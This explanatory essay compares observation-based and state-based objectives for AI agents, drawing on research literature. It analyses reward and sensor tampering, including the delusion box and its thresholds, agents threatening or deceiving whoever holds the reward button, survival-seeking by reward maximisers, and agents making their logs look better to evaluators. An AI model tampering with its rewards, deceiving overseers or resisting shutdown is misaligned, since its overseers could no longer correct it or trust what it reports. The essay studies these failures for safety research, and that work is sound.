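# Whether AI agents should maximise observations or pursue defined goals

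## What an agent's objective can be about

An artificial agent is a system that acts on some part of the world, receives information back through sensors, and chooses each action for its expected effect on some quantity, called its objective. Examples include a robot arm that sorts fruit and a program that plays chess. The agent's designer has to decide whether the objective measures something about the agent's observations, which are whatever its sensors deliver, or conditions in the world, which the sensors reveal only in part. A robot whose objective is a tidy picture and a robot whose objective is a tidy room will often do the same things, until the first finds an easy way to tidy the picture without tidying the room. Designers nearly always want the tidy room. The behaviour they want, called the intended behaviour, can differ considerably from what the objective literally scores.

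### The loop between agent and world

Formal work on agents starts from a loop. The world is in some state, which is how things stand at that moment, whether or not any sensor shows it. The agent takes an action, which changes the state (with some chance of going wrong), and the agent then receives an observation that depends on the new state. The classic account in AI is *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). Its model, the partially observable Markov decision process or POMDP, specifies the possible states, actions and observations, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a turns state s into state s′, and the probability O(s′, a, o) that the agent then observes o.

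An agent in this position never gets to look at the state itself. It has its history, the sequence of its actions and observations so far, and from the history it can compute a belief, which is a probability for every state the world might be in. Each new action and observation updates the belief by Bayes's rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability that the action led to each place. The factor in front of it weights that probability by how well the place fits the new observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

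Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four cells and a goal in the third. The robot recognises the goal cell when it is there, but the other three look identical, and one move in ten goes the wrong way. It starts equally likely to be in cell 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal, which makes the probabilities for those cells 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Neither observation identifies the robot's cell, but by combining them with its memory of the two moves, the robot can infer that it is probably in cell 4.

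An agent needs T and O to do this calculation. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that both are given, which is reasonable for a corridor but impractical for a kitchen. An agent can instead learn them from experience. The result is a world model, which *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) defines as a learned model of the environment's dynamics that an agent can run forward to imagine future states and plan. Latent variables are quantities in a world model that the agent infers but never observes directly, such as the robot's position in the corridor.

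A reward is a number that the agent, or the process that trains it, receives as a signal of success. In a POMDP, the reward is by definition a function of the true state and the action. In a working machine, something has to measure the state and send the number, so a reward that reaches the agent is part of its observation, just as pixels are. A utility function is an objective that assigns a number to each history or state. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) assigns every possible history a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility over the future, usually with less weight on later steps.

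*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) discusses the reward hypothesis, the widespread assumption that numbers can express every goal. It draws on a proof by Bowling and colleagues that a standard reward function can represent a set of preferences only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires a definite ranking of every pair of outcomes. Someone who thinks justice and happiness cannot be compared therefore has a goal that no such function can represent. The example that follows uses fruit on plates, which doesn't raise this problem, so numbers are adequate for it.

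### The apricot on the plate

Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of a robot whose designers want it to put one apricot on a plate. The robot receives a video feed of the room, plus a reward whenever a human observer sees an apricot on the plate and presses a button. The apricot's presence is a latent variable, and the video and button press are observations that usually accompany it.

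Leave the button out, let the camera do the scoring, and put some illustrative numbers on the rest. The robot can do the work: fetch an apricot and set it on the plate, which succeeds with probability 0.9. The camera (together with the software that reads its pictures) is right 95% of the time, whether or not there is an apricot. If the robot works, the chance that the camera shows an apricot is

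0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

The robot can also hold a picture of an apricot up to the camera on a screen. The camera then shows an apricot with probability 1, but the plate holds one with probability only 0.1, the chance that somebody else put one there.

| Action | Camera shows an apricot | Plate holds an apricot |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 0.86 | 0.9 |
| Hold up the screen | 1 | 0.1 |

An observation-based objective is computed from the content of observations. If it gives 1 when the camera shows an apricot and 0 otherwise, the screen scores 1 and the work scores 0.86. A state-based goal is computed from states, as estimated by the agent's world model. If it gives 1 when there is an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise, the work scores 0.9 and the screen scores 0.1. Both robots have the same world model and agree on every number in the table. The robot with the screen correctly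 expects the plate to be empty, but its objective depends only on what the camera shows.

A better camera does not solve the problem, because with accuracy q, working produces a picture of an apricot with probability 0.1 + 0.8q, which is only 0.9 even with a perfect camera. Real automatic judges are also imperfect. *FailBench* (2026) tested whether thirteen vision-language models, which take in images and text together, could tell which of 2,197 recorded attempts by robots to handle objects had succeeded. The best model reached a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gets 0.5. Assuming errors are equally likely on successes and failures, an accuracy of 0.77 gives working a score of about 0.72, compared with 1 for the screen.

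What would help is taking away the screen. As long as fetching the fruit is the best available way to get the picture, the observation-based objective produces the intended behaviour, and Arbital grants as much. The trouble comes with a wider range of action. Holding up the screen is a case of tampering, which means changing the sensors, the reward or the evaluator instead of the thing they are meant to report. (Older writing often calls it wireheading.)

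The example also shows that a state-based goal must take account of the robot's actions as well as its observations. Suppose the camera shows an apricot. If the robot has done the work, its belief that the plate holds one is 0.855 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.994. If it held up the screen instead, the same picture leaves that belief at 0.1. The two cases differ only in what the robot did. Hibbard makes the need for both inputs explicit in his proposal for writing such goals, which he calls model-based utility functions.

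The choice between maximising observations and pursuing a defined goal matters even for a robot that isn't clever enough to think of screens. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came close to a controlled comparison of the two objectives as training signals. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer, with a partly open upper drawer as a distraction. Copies of one starting policy were trained on different rewards, including scores from Robometer, a learned model that rates frames from the robot's camera, and the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. Training on Robometer's scores raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, the latter within the margin of error.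 On a physical arm, the policies trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record.

Training pushed the policy towards opening the wrong drawer because, unlike most failures, it looks like progress. This happened without any tampering with the camera. Luo and colleagues also found a fix that still bases the reward on images. They re-rendered the frames with every object not named in the instruction back in its starting position, then scored those frames instead. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, about as good a result as using the simulator's record. An observation-based reward can therefore do well if someone engineers the observation, but re-rendering a scene requires knowing where its objects are, which means knowing the state.

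### Targets and general quantities

People who talk about agents that "maximise observations" often mean agents that have no particular target and seek out whatever is new or informative. Whether an objective names a target or rewards a general quantity, such as novelty, is a separate question from whether it is defined over observations or states. All four combinations are possible.

| | Names a target | Rewards a general quantity |
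|---|---|---|
| Ranges over observations | The camera shows an apricot | The camera's pictures vary as much as possible |
| Ranges over states | An apricot is on the plate | The robot spreads its time over as many places as possible |

Objectives in the right-hand column are intrinsic objectives. The best-known are curiosity, which rewards surprise, learning or information gained, and empowerment, which rewards the influence an agent's actions can have on what comes next. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) treats the difference between the columns as one of degree, on a spectrum from narrow, task-specific rewards to general information-seeking. The paper suggests that agents with good enough world models could explore usefully without any task reward, but its argument is conceptual and it reports no experiments. An agent of that kind would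 put an apricot on a plate only if doing so happened to be informative.

The two cells on the right are easy to confuse, but a rescue robot illustrates the difference. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that must explore unknown ground to find an injured person. A natural general objective is to maximise entropy, a measure of how evenly something spreads over its possibilities. Suppose the robot stands still and turns its camera through eight directions, each with a different view and an equal share of the time. The entropy of its observations is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, but the entropy of its position is zero, and it doesn't find the injured person. The camera's angle is also part of the state of the world, so "maximise the entropy of states" is too imprecise as well, and the designers have to specify the robot's position.

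*The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) shows that the gap between observation entropy and state entropy depends on the sensors. If every state looks the same, all policies have the same observation entropy, though their state entropies can differ enormously. If each state has its own unique observation, the two entropies are equal. Between these extremes, state entropy is at least observation entropy minus the average noise in the sensors. Varied observations are therefore decent evidence of varied states when the sensors are reliable, but not when much of the variety is noise.

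An agent's goal can be about the state of the world or about the agent's own observations. The textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments* discusses goals alongside preferences over states of the world. In Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, however, the "goal-seeking agent" gets a utility of 1 at the moment it reaches its goal, and the test for reaching it depends only on the agent's observations. Ring and Orseau give their agents a "delusion box" that can rewrite observations, and they argue that the goal-seeking agent will use it.

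Current robots have goals about what they observe. In the system that Zholus and colleagues built, the user supplies a single photograph of how things should look at the end, and an encoder turns it into a list of numerical features. The planner then searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome has the closest features, measured by the sum of the absolute differences. The researchers describe the photograph as defining the final state of the environment, which is a harmless simplification for grasping, lifting and placing objects. But the planner compares only image features. These features are what the paper calls "latent", so a target in the system's latent space is still a target for what the camera sees. If the photograph showed an apricot on a plate, a screen that filled the camera's view with the same photograph would count as an almost perfect result.

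### Inside the agent

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* draws a boundary between agent and environment and finds four kinds of thing a utility function can range over: environment states, observations and, on the agent's side of the boundary, internal states and actions. A machine that wants as many paperclips in the universe as possible has a utility function over environment states, and one that wants to build itself a perfect virtual reality has a utility function over observations. A "happiness bot" that cares only about being happy assigns utility to its own internal states. The essay's "twitch-bot", which just wants to twitch, assigns utility to actions themselves. For the apricot robot, an objective over internal states could score its stored belief about the plate, and an objective over actions could score the motion of setting something down, with or without fruit in the gripper.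 Mixed objectives are also common; a utilitarian who refuses to break certain rules, for example, cares about both states and actions.

Environment states and internal states need to be distinguished carefully, because an agent has access to its environment only through its internal states. The robot must use its belief about the plate to score a goal about the plate. If it updates correctly, it cannot expect to improve its score by managing that belief. After doing the work, it has a 0.86 probability of seeing an apricot, which would raise its belief that one is there to 0.994, and a 0.14 probability of seeing none, which would lower that belief to 0.32. The weighted average is 0.9, the same as its belief before looking, so choosing whether to look does not change its expected score.

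General quantities lack this protection. Zamboni and colleagues studied agents that cannot observe their true states and instead maximise the entropy of the states they believe they have visited. Such an agent has an incentive to stay uncertain, because the less it knows about where it is, the more places it can believe it has been. They call this the hallucination problem. To counter it, they subtract a penalty for uncertain beliefs from the objective. With a good approximation of the belief, the resulting agent performed nearly as well as one that maximises the entropy of the true states.

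## Scoring what the sensors report

With an observation-based objective, the designer doesn't have to define an apricot. There are two common ways to write such an objective. The first is to reserve part of every observation for a reward and define the utility of a history as the latest reward, u(h) = rₜ, which the agent adds up over the steps ahead. The reward can come from any source, such as a person with a button or a program that reads the camera. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) imagines a humanoid robot whose reward combines its battery level with rewards and punishments from a teacher. The second is to write a test, a function g(o₁, …, oₜ) that gives 1 when the observations so far meet some condition and 0 otherwise. For example, the condition could be that three camera frames in a row show an apricot on the plate.

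Either way, the agent looks for the plan that gets the rewarded observation most reliably, soonest or with the least effort, depending on the objective. As with the apricot and the screen, this works as long as the intended plan is the best one available. That is true for a chess program that gets 1 for a win and can only make legal moves, because it has to win to get the 1. It may not be true for a self-driving car. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

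The condition is stricter than it looks because it covers plans that nobody has thought of. Even a video game can fail it. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right moves in the right order, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is rewarded for not seeing any mess, so it could close its eyes. Capping the reward rules out strategies that earn extremely large rewards, but it doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes, since that earns only the ordinary reward for a clean office.

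### AIXI

To work out where an observation-based objective leads when the agent is very good at finding plans, theorists use AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent. Its action at step k is aₖ, the observation and reward that follow are oₖ and rₖ, and its life ends at step m. The whole agent fits in one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

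The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that might be the world, taking the agent's actions as input and producing observations and rewards. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches both everything the agent has received so far and the particular future being considered. A program of length ℓ(q) bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one, and simple explanations start with an advantage. The square brackets contain the total reward from now on. The alternating max and Σ signs describe how AIXI plans. It averages over the possible observations and rewards at each step and assumes that it will always take the best action.

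AIXI therefore begins by considering every program and learns by discarding those that experience contradicts. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds weighted more heavily. AIXI can still get less than the highest possible reward in some worlds. No computer can run it, although Hutter describes an approximation that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a small version of poker without knowing the rules. AIXI is useful for judging objectives because, if it does the wrong thing, we can rule out a lack of intelligence as the reason.

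AIXI maximises its reward regardless of where the reward comes from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the hope that, if programmers press a reward button when they like what AIXI does, AIXI will use its intelligence to work out what they value. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, explains why this could go badly. If Bob holds the button, AIXI can do what he wants, but it can also threaten him, deceive him or get somebody else to take his place. Heinisch pictures the agent as watching bars on a screen, which represent nothing to it, and wanting them as high as possible by any means.

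Hutter guessed in 2012 that AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, because an agent that did so would die and lose its future reward. He compared such hacking to taking drugs. But he referred readers to Ring and Orseau, who had reached the opposite conclusion the year before.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's delusion box is a filter between the world and the agent. The world produces an observation oₑ, and the agent receives o = d(oₑ), where d is a small program that the agent writes as part of its action. At the start, d leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it at any step. The rest of the world cannot access it. A picture of an apricot held up to a camera is a crude delusion box with one fixed output.

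The agent has to discover that it has a box, so the arguments depend on P, the probability it assigns to having one.

Take the reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is its latest reward, between 0 and 1. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1. If it does so, its expected reward per step is at least P. Suppose instead that it leaves the box alone and earns an average of r in the worlds that contain one. Ring and Orseau give honesty the benefit of the doubt and let the agent earn the full 1 in worlds without a box, which makes its expected reward at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1. Using the box is certainly better once

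P > P × r + 1 − P, which rearranges to P > 1 ÷ (2 − r)

With an honest reward of r = 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time P passes 0.67. With r = 0.9, it does so by the time P passes 0.91. A higher honest reward delays the switch, but only a perfect reward, r = 1, prevents it.

Those figures are upper limits, and more realistic assumptions lower them. If the agent expects to earn r whether or not there is a box, it compares P with r directly. A robot with a long future can also test its guess before committing to it. Suppose it lives for 100 steps and spends the first one trying the box. If there is no box, it earns nothing for that step and goes back to work for the remaining 99. Trying then beats working when P > r ÷ (100 − 99r).

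| Average honest reward | Ring and Orseau's limit | Same honest reward with or without a box | One trial step out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

When a failed trial is this cheap, an 8% suspicion is enough to make a robot with a very good job test the box.

The goal-seeking agent has a test in place of a reward. It can pass only once, and each step of delay halves what passing is worth. Let s be the length of the shortest string of observations that passes the test, and n the number of steps in the honest plan. Feeding itself that string through the box is worth at least P × 2^(−s), and the honest plan is worth at most 2^(−n), so the agent uses the box once

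P > 2^(s − n)

If the test needs three frames of an apricot and the honest job takes six steps, the threshold is 2^(−3), or 1/8. The threshold depends only on the gap between the two lengths, so one possible defence is a test that only a long string of observations can pass. If the test demands footage of the whole job, then s = n and the threshold rises to 1, which no belief can exceed. But this holds only if the honest plan never fails. If the plan succeeds nine times in ten, it is worth 0.9 × 2^(−n), and a robot that is more than 90% sure of the box will still prefer to fake the footage.

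The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it has an incentive to make the world easy to predict. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the agent's remaining hypotheses, by weight, so the number of mistakes it makes before settling on a hypothesis is roughly −log₂ of that hypothesis's starting weight. The hypothesis "there is a box" covers many possible worlds and has a much larger starting weight than any complete description of the true one. If these weights were 1/8 and 2^(−100), the agent would make about 3 mistakes before accepting that it has a box, compared with about 100 before it understood the world. It would program the box to output something monotonous long before then.

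The box affects these agents differently. The reinforcement-learning agent can alter the reward and let everything else through, so it stays well informed about a world it no longer needs to serve. The other two have to overwrite the observations themselves, which leaves them blind. Everitt and colleagues point out that this makes tampering less attractive when the agent and its reward function share a camera, because the agent may need the picture to decide what to do next. Giving the reward function its own separate camera removes that deterrent. (Ring and Orseau's fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, has little use for the box.)

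Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", reserving stronger words for the cases where they have a proof. Hibbard also notes that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. The algebra behind the first two thresholds is correct and doesn't depend on AIXI's preference for short programs, but it doesn't show that P ever gets high enough. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored as much as necessary. However, as Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI explores only when it expects the knowledge to be useful, and stops once it is sure enough of its surroundings. An agent that earns 0.99 per step and has seen no evidence of a box might never look for one. The argument about the prediction-seeking agent is even less rigorous, because it infers that the agent uses the box immediately from the fact that the agent believes in it,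 without calculating the value of either choice.

Everitt and colleagues draw the agent's decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can have a reason to tamper with its sensor only if the diagram contains a route from an action, through the workings of the sensor, to a later reward. Such a route doesn't prove that the agent has a reason, because an arrow shows only that one thing can influence another. The researchers therefore claim only that a standard reinforcement-learning agent "may" have tampering as a goal, and then build an example in which it does. An agent on a grid earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. Stepping on a certain tile sticks a picture of a diamond on its lens, and the most rewarding plan is to cover all four visible squares with such pictures and stand in the goal area.

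*AIXIjs* (2017), a browser demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a more direct version, a grid tile that lets the agent replace all later rewards with the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶. These toy worlds show that the logic works when the opportunity exists, but not how often a real robot would encounter it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* called for experiments in which the opportunity arises naturally, such as physics simulations where an agent can bend the light near its own camera.

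### When the agent can lose its code

AIXI cannot die in the ordinary sense, because nothing in the world can alter its program. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a video game player who watches a screen and presses buttons without thinking that the game is running them. But a robot's program runs on a chip that people can tamper with. Ring and Orseau therefore change the set-up so that the world can read and overwrite the agent's code, and ask what a reward-maximiser with a delusion box would do.

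They simplify the problem by allowing only two programs, the agent's original code and a "simpleton" that takes the same action forever and sets the box to output a reward of 0. The agent can still see what is really going on, since it needs the box only for the reward.

The best possible agent sets its reward to 1 at every step while its original code is intact, and the reward is 0 when the simpleton is running. An agent built only to survive has the same utility at every step, because its utility is 1 when its code is intact and 0 when it isn't. The two agents also look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices. Reward from outside the box no longer matters, and the agent only has to protect its ability to keep the box switched on.

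That is close to a proof, but only for the narrow case of an agent that already knows exactly how its world works, with only one alternative program. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way. They offer informed speculation about the other agents. A goal-seeking agent has to blind itself to use the box, so it might first look for somewhere safe, which could mean hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has a worse dilemma, because the information that would keep it alive also brings prediction errors.

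A survival agent still won't survive well in every world. Ring and Orseau describe one in which an action deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent gives that possibility enough weight, it never tries the action again, even if the danger has passed and the action would now teach it something important for staying alive.

Whether an agent tries to survive also depends on the sign of its rewards, which can look like a mere convention. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define death as receiving no more observations, and prove that a reward-maximiser treats it exactly like a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, and seeks death if they are all negative.

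*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which subtracting the same amount from every reward changes the agent's choice. At each step, the agent can take a safe action for a reward of 1 or a risky one for a reward of 2, but the risky action has a one-in-two chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If 3 is subtracted from both rewards, the risky action's reward is still higher by 1 at any step the agent survives, but always playing safe is now worth −2 and always taking the risk is worth −1/3. The agent now takes the risk, because an early end spares it further penalties.

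Ring and Orseau's rewards run from 0 to 1, so their agent tries to preserve itself. A designer could shift the scale downwards to stop the agent from fighting to stay switched on, but an agent that seeks its own destruction won't do a task such as fetching apricots either. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne have since argued more broadly that advanced reward-maximisers would seek power at their creators' expense.

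### Blue blocks and blue paint

Even if the sensors are completely secure, there is a problem with scoring what they report, at least if the score depends on one observation at a time. Suppose the designers want a robot to gather all the blue blocks in a room, and reward it at each step for the amount of blue in its camera image. This might work very well if the robot can only pick up blocks and put them down. If it also has a brush and a tin of blue paint, it can earn much more reward by painting the walls, even though the camera is working perfectly. Ring and Orseau mention in passing another robot whose sensors work perfectly. It is rewarded for moving forward without hitting anything, and soon learns to drive in circles.

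A wise and decent person would judge images better than a blue-pixel counter does, but even with unlimited time they couldn't say whether a completely black image is good or bad, because that depends on what is happening in the dark. An image of people dying might be real or a clever fake. Many different states of the world can produce the same image, and nobody can tell from the image alone which one did. Scoring the last four frames together helps a little, but different states of the world can also produce the same short run of frames.

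The designer therefore has to choose scores by the behaviour they will produce, not by how good each image is. That behaviour depends on everything the robot can do, including what it can do with paint, so the same reward can be excellent for one robot and useless for another. If every image uniquely identified the state of the world, and the world had finitely many states and no element of chance, there would always be a way to score single states that makes only desirable behaviour optimal.

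This argument, like those about AIXI, concerns an agent that plans how to get the most reward and carries out the plan. A neural network that learns from rewards need not become such an agent. Each reward adjusts the network after it has acted, strengthening whatever produced the action. A robot rewarded for picking up rubbish may only acquire the habit of noticing rubbish and putting it in the bin, and might ignore the paint. This possibility is a serious objection to treating these results as forecasts. But a flawed reward can still teach the wrong behaviour, as it did with the robots that learned to open the wrong drawer without planning to fool anybody.

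Designers who want to keep an observation-based objective have a better option, which is to score the whole history. The history includes the robot's actions, so it shows the brush strokes as well as the blue. Everitt and colleagues show that this can always work in principle, provided some fixed way of acting reliably does the job. The reward function gives 1 as long as the agent has followed that way of acting, and 0 once it departs from it. In their diamond world, it would reward the agent for going up one square, going right and then stopping, and the fake diamonds would earn nothing.

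But a designer who can write that reward function already knows what the robot should do at every step, and could program it directly. A useful reward has to measure success without requiring the designer to know the route in advance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* likewise says of its cleaning robot that some reward over actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but that this reward often involves such complicated long-term dependencies that nobody could use it.

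The practical alternative is to have people watch recordings of whole attempts and say which they prefer. They can catch the painter if the recording shows the paint. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) examines what happens when evaluators see only part of what an agent does. In its simple examples, an agent installs software and the human evaluator sees only a log file. Training on the evaluator's preferences can favour an agent whose logs consistently make its results look better than they are. The evaluator also dislikes long logs, and an agent may choose a worse way of working because it leaves a better impression.

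Designers can go further and score the agent's reasoning or its beliefs about the world, which is the basis of Hibbard's proposal. If a robot reaches for the brush because it expects to see more blue pixels, its reasoning reveals the problem before it paints anything. But a person or program has to interpret that reasoning correctly. Everitt and colleagues warn that if a reward function interprets the agent's beliefs incorrectly, the agent may be able to earn its reward by reaching a belief state that the function wrongly scores as success.

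## Rewarding curiosity

A curiosity objective also scores an agent's beliefs, but only by how wrong they are or how much they change, so nobody has to define what counts as an apricot. Designers first turned to curiosity because an agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may never reach it by chance, which leaves it nothing to learn from. Some researchers have gone further and removed the goal altogether.

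### Four kinds of curiosity reward

The simplest kind rewards prediction error. The agent's world model gives a probability to every possible next observation, and the reward is the surprise of the one that arrives:

r = −log₂ p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ)

An observation with a predicted probability of 1/2 gives a reward of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1000 gives about 10 bits. For camera images, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses the squared distance between the image's predicted and actual features, which measures the same thing if the errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.

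Learning progress rewards improvement instead of error. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who worked out much of the theory of artificial curiosity, proposed it in 1991. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a practical version in which the world model predicts an observation, learns from it and then predicts it again:

r = error before learning − error after learning

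If an agent is rewarded for improving its model's predictions, it gets no reward for observations the model already predicts accurately and, in principle, none for those the model can't learn to predict. In practice, a large neural network can reduce its error on almost any image, even one of static, by memorising it. It is therefore safer to measure improvement on examples the network wasn't trained on.

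Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. If θ is one possible account of the world and h is the history before the observation o, then

r = Σ(θ) p(θ | h, o) × log₂ [p(θ | h, o) ÷ p(θ | h)]

The reward is zero when the observation leaves every account as probable as before, however surprising the observation was.

The fourth kind measures novelty. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a neural network f* whose weights are random and never change. It turns each observation into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. A second network, f, learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent has had so far, and its error is the reward:

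r = ‖f(o) − f*(o)‖²

The error is larger for less familiar observations, so it gives a rough measure of how often the agent has seen something similar. Calculating it doesn't require predicting what comes next.

### The noisy television

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal et al., 2017) credits Schmidhuber with the standard counterexample, an agent watching white noise on a television. Every frame is new, and the agent can never learn to predict the next one.

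Suppose a simpler screen shows one of eight equally likely images whenever the robot looks. The robot starts with two hypotheses of equal weight, that the images are random or that they follow a particular fixed order. The fixed order predicts one image for the first look, but there is a 7/8 chance that the screen shows a different one. If it does, the surprise is 4 bits, because the robot had given the image it sees a probability of 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. The image also rules out the fixed order, which raises the probability of the random hypothesis from 1/2 to 1 and gives an information gain of 1 bit.

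The robot now has a perfect model of the screen. Each new observation still gives −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits of surprise, but the information gain is zero. An agent that maximises prediction error will keep watching, and a better world model won't help, because the screen itself is unpredictable.

Information gain solves the problem only if the agent gains information about the right thing. Belikov points out that a fair die gives log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, at every throw if the world model treats the face of the die as a hidden state. Similarly, the agent eventually has nothing left to learn about how the screen works, but each time it looks, it gains new information about which image the screen is showing.

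| Curiosity reward | What the screen pays once the robot knows it is random |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 3 bits per glance |
| Learning progress, measured on fresh images | 0 |
| Information gain about how the screen works | 0 |
| Information gain about which image is showing | 3 bits per glance |
| Random network distillation | Falls towards 0 as the eight images become familiar |

Random network distillation does well here because there are only eight images to learn. If the screen showed new static every time, the method would keep rewarding the agent for much longer.

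### Curious agents in games

Pathak and colleagues tried to keep irrelevant noise from affecting the curiosity reward. They trained a network to infer an agent's action from the views before and after it. Leaves moving in the wind don't help identify the action, so this training doesn't encourage the network to represent them in the features it learns. The researchers then based the reward on the error in predicting those features instead of the raw pixels.

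They tested this in a nine-room map from the shooting game Doom, where the game's only reward was one point for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps from the vest, a standard learning agent scored 0% and the same agent with the curiosity reward scored 100%. Starting 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two-thirds of its runs (there seem to have been only three), while the standard agent and one that predicted raw pixels never did. They then replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. From the nearer starting point, the curious agent still scored 100%, while the pixel-predicting agent struggled.

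Burda and colleagues then removed the games' rewards. They ran curious agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the score only to evaluate them. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it leaks information about the task. In some games, an agent can get a high score just by trying to stay alive. With features like those of Pathak and colleagues, the curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. One agent found 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. In a two-player version of Pong with a curious agent on each side, the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator.

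This is impressive for agents that nobody had told to win, but games favour curious agents. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange levels so that skilful play leads to new sights. In Breakout, hitting more bricks makes the pattern of the remaining bricks more complicated, and losing the last life brings back the familiar opening screen, so searching for novelty also earns points. In a few games, including Ice Hockey, the curious agents could do worse than random play. A kitchen, unlike a game, is not designed so that useful actions lead to new sights.

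Burda and colleagues also tested the noisy television in a maze with nine rooms and a reward in the farthest one. Before they added the television, the agent never found the reward without curiosity, but usually learned to reach it every time with curiosity. When they added a television and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the reward eventually.

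The same kind of features that had filtered out the white noise in Doom failed on the television because the agent now had the remote control. These features keep whatever the agent's actions affect, so they filter out leaves and static but keep a television that responds to a button. Such features, which Belikov calls an easy workaround for noise, work only on noise that the agent doesn't cause.

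For hard tasks with a rare reward, the practical lesson was to combine a curiosity reward with the task's own reward. Random network distillation, combined with the game's score, was the first method to exceed average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's underlying state. Pathak and colleagues also found that an agent first trained to explore one Doom map with a curiosity reward learned to find the vest in a different map faster than an agent starting from scratch.

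### Curiosity in training language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same rewards to language models. A common way to train a model to reason is to give it maths problems, let it write many solutions, and reward those whose final answer a program marks as correct. The model then tends to settle on a few familiar methods. A curiosity bonus is supposed to keep it trying others.

It is difficult to decide what counts as new. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can raise its score on the measures of novelty that take less compute by writing incoherent text. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, saw this happen when they gave a bonus for novelty on every answer. Training became unstable because the model could get more reward with what they call "novel garbage". Counting how often the model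 has tried each kind of solution doesn't work well either. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, sorted solutions into cells by their overall content and found that most landed in the same few cells.

Dai and colleagues instead rewarded the model for solutions to which it had assigned a low probability, measured by the average surprise per word or word-fragment. They capped the bonus at a fraction of the reward for the answer, so that novelty could not make up for a wrong answer. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks rose from 48.2% to 50.6% when they kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly. When they never reduced the bonus, accuracy stayed at 48.2%.

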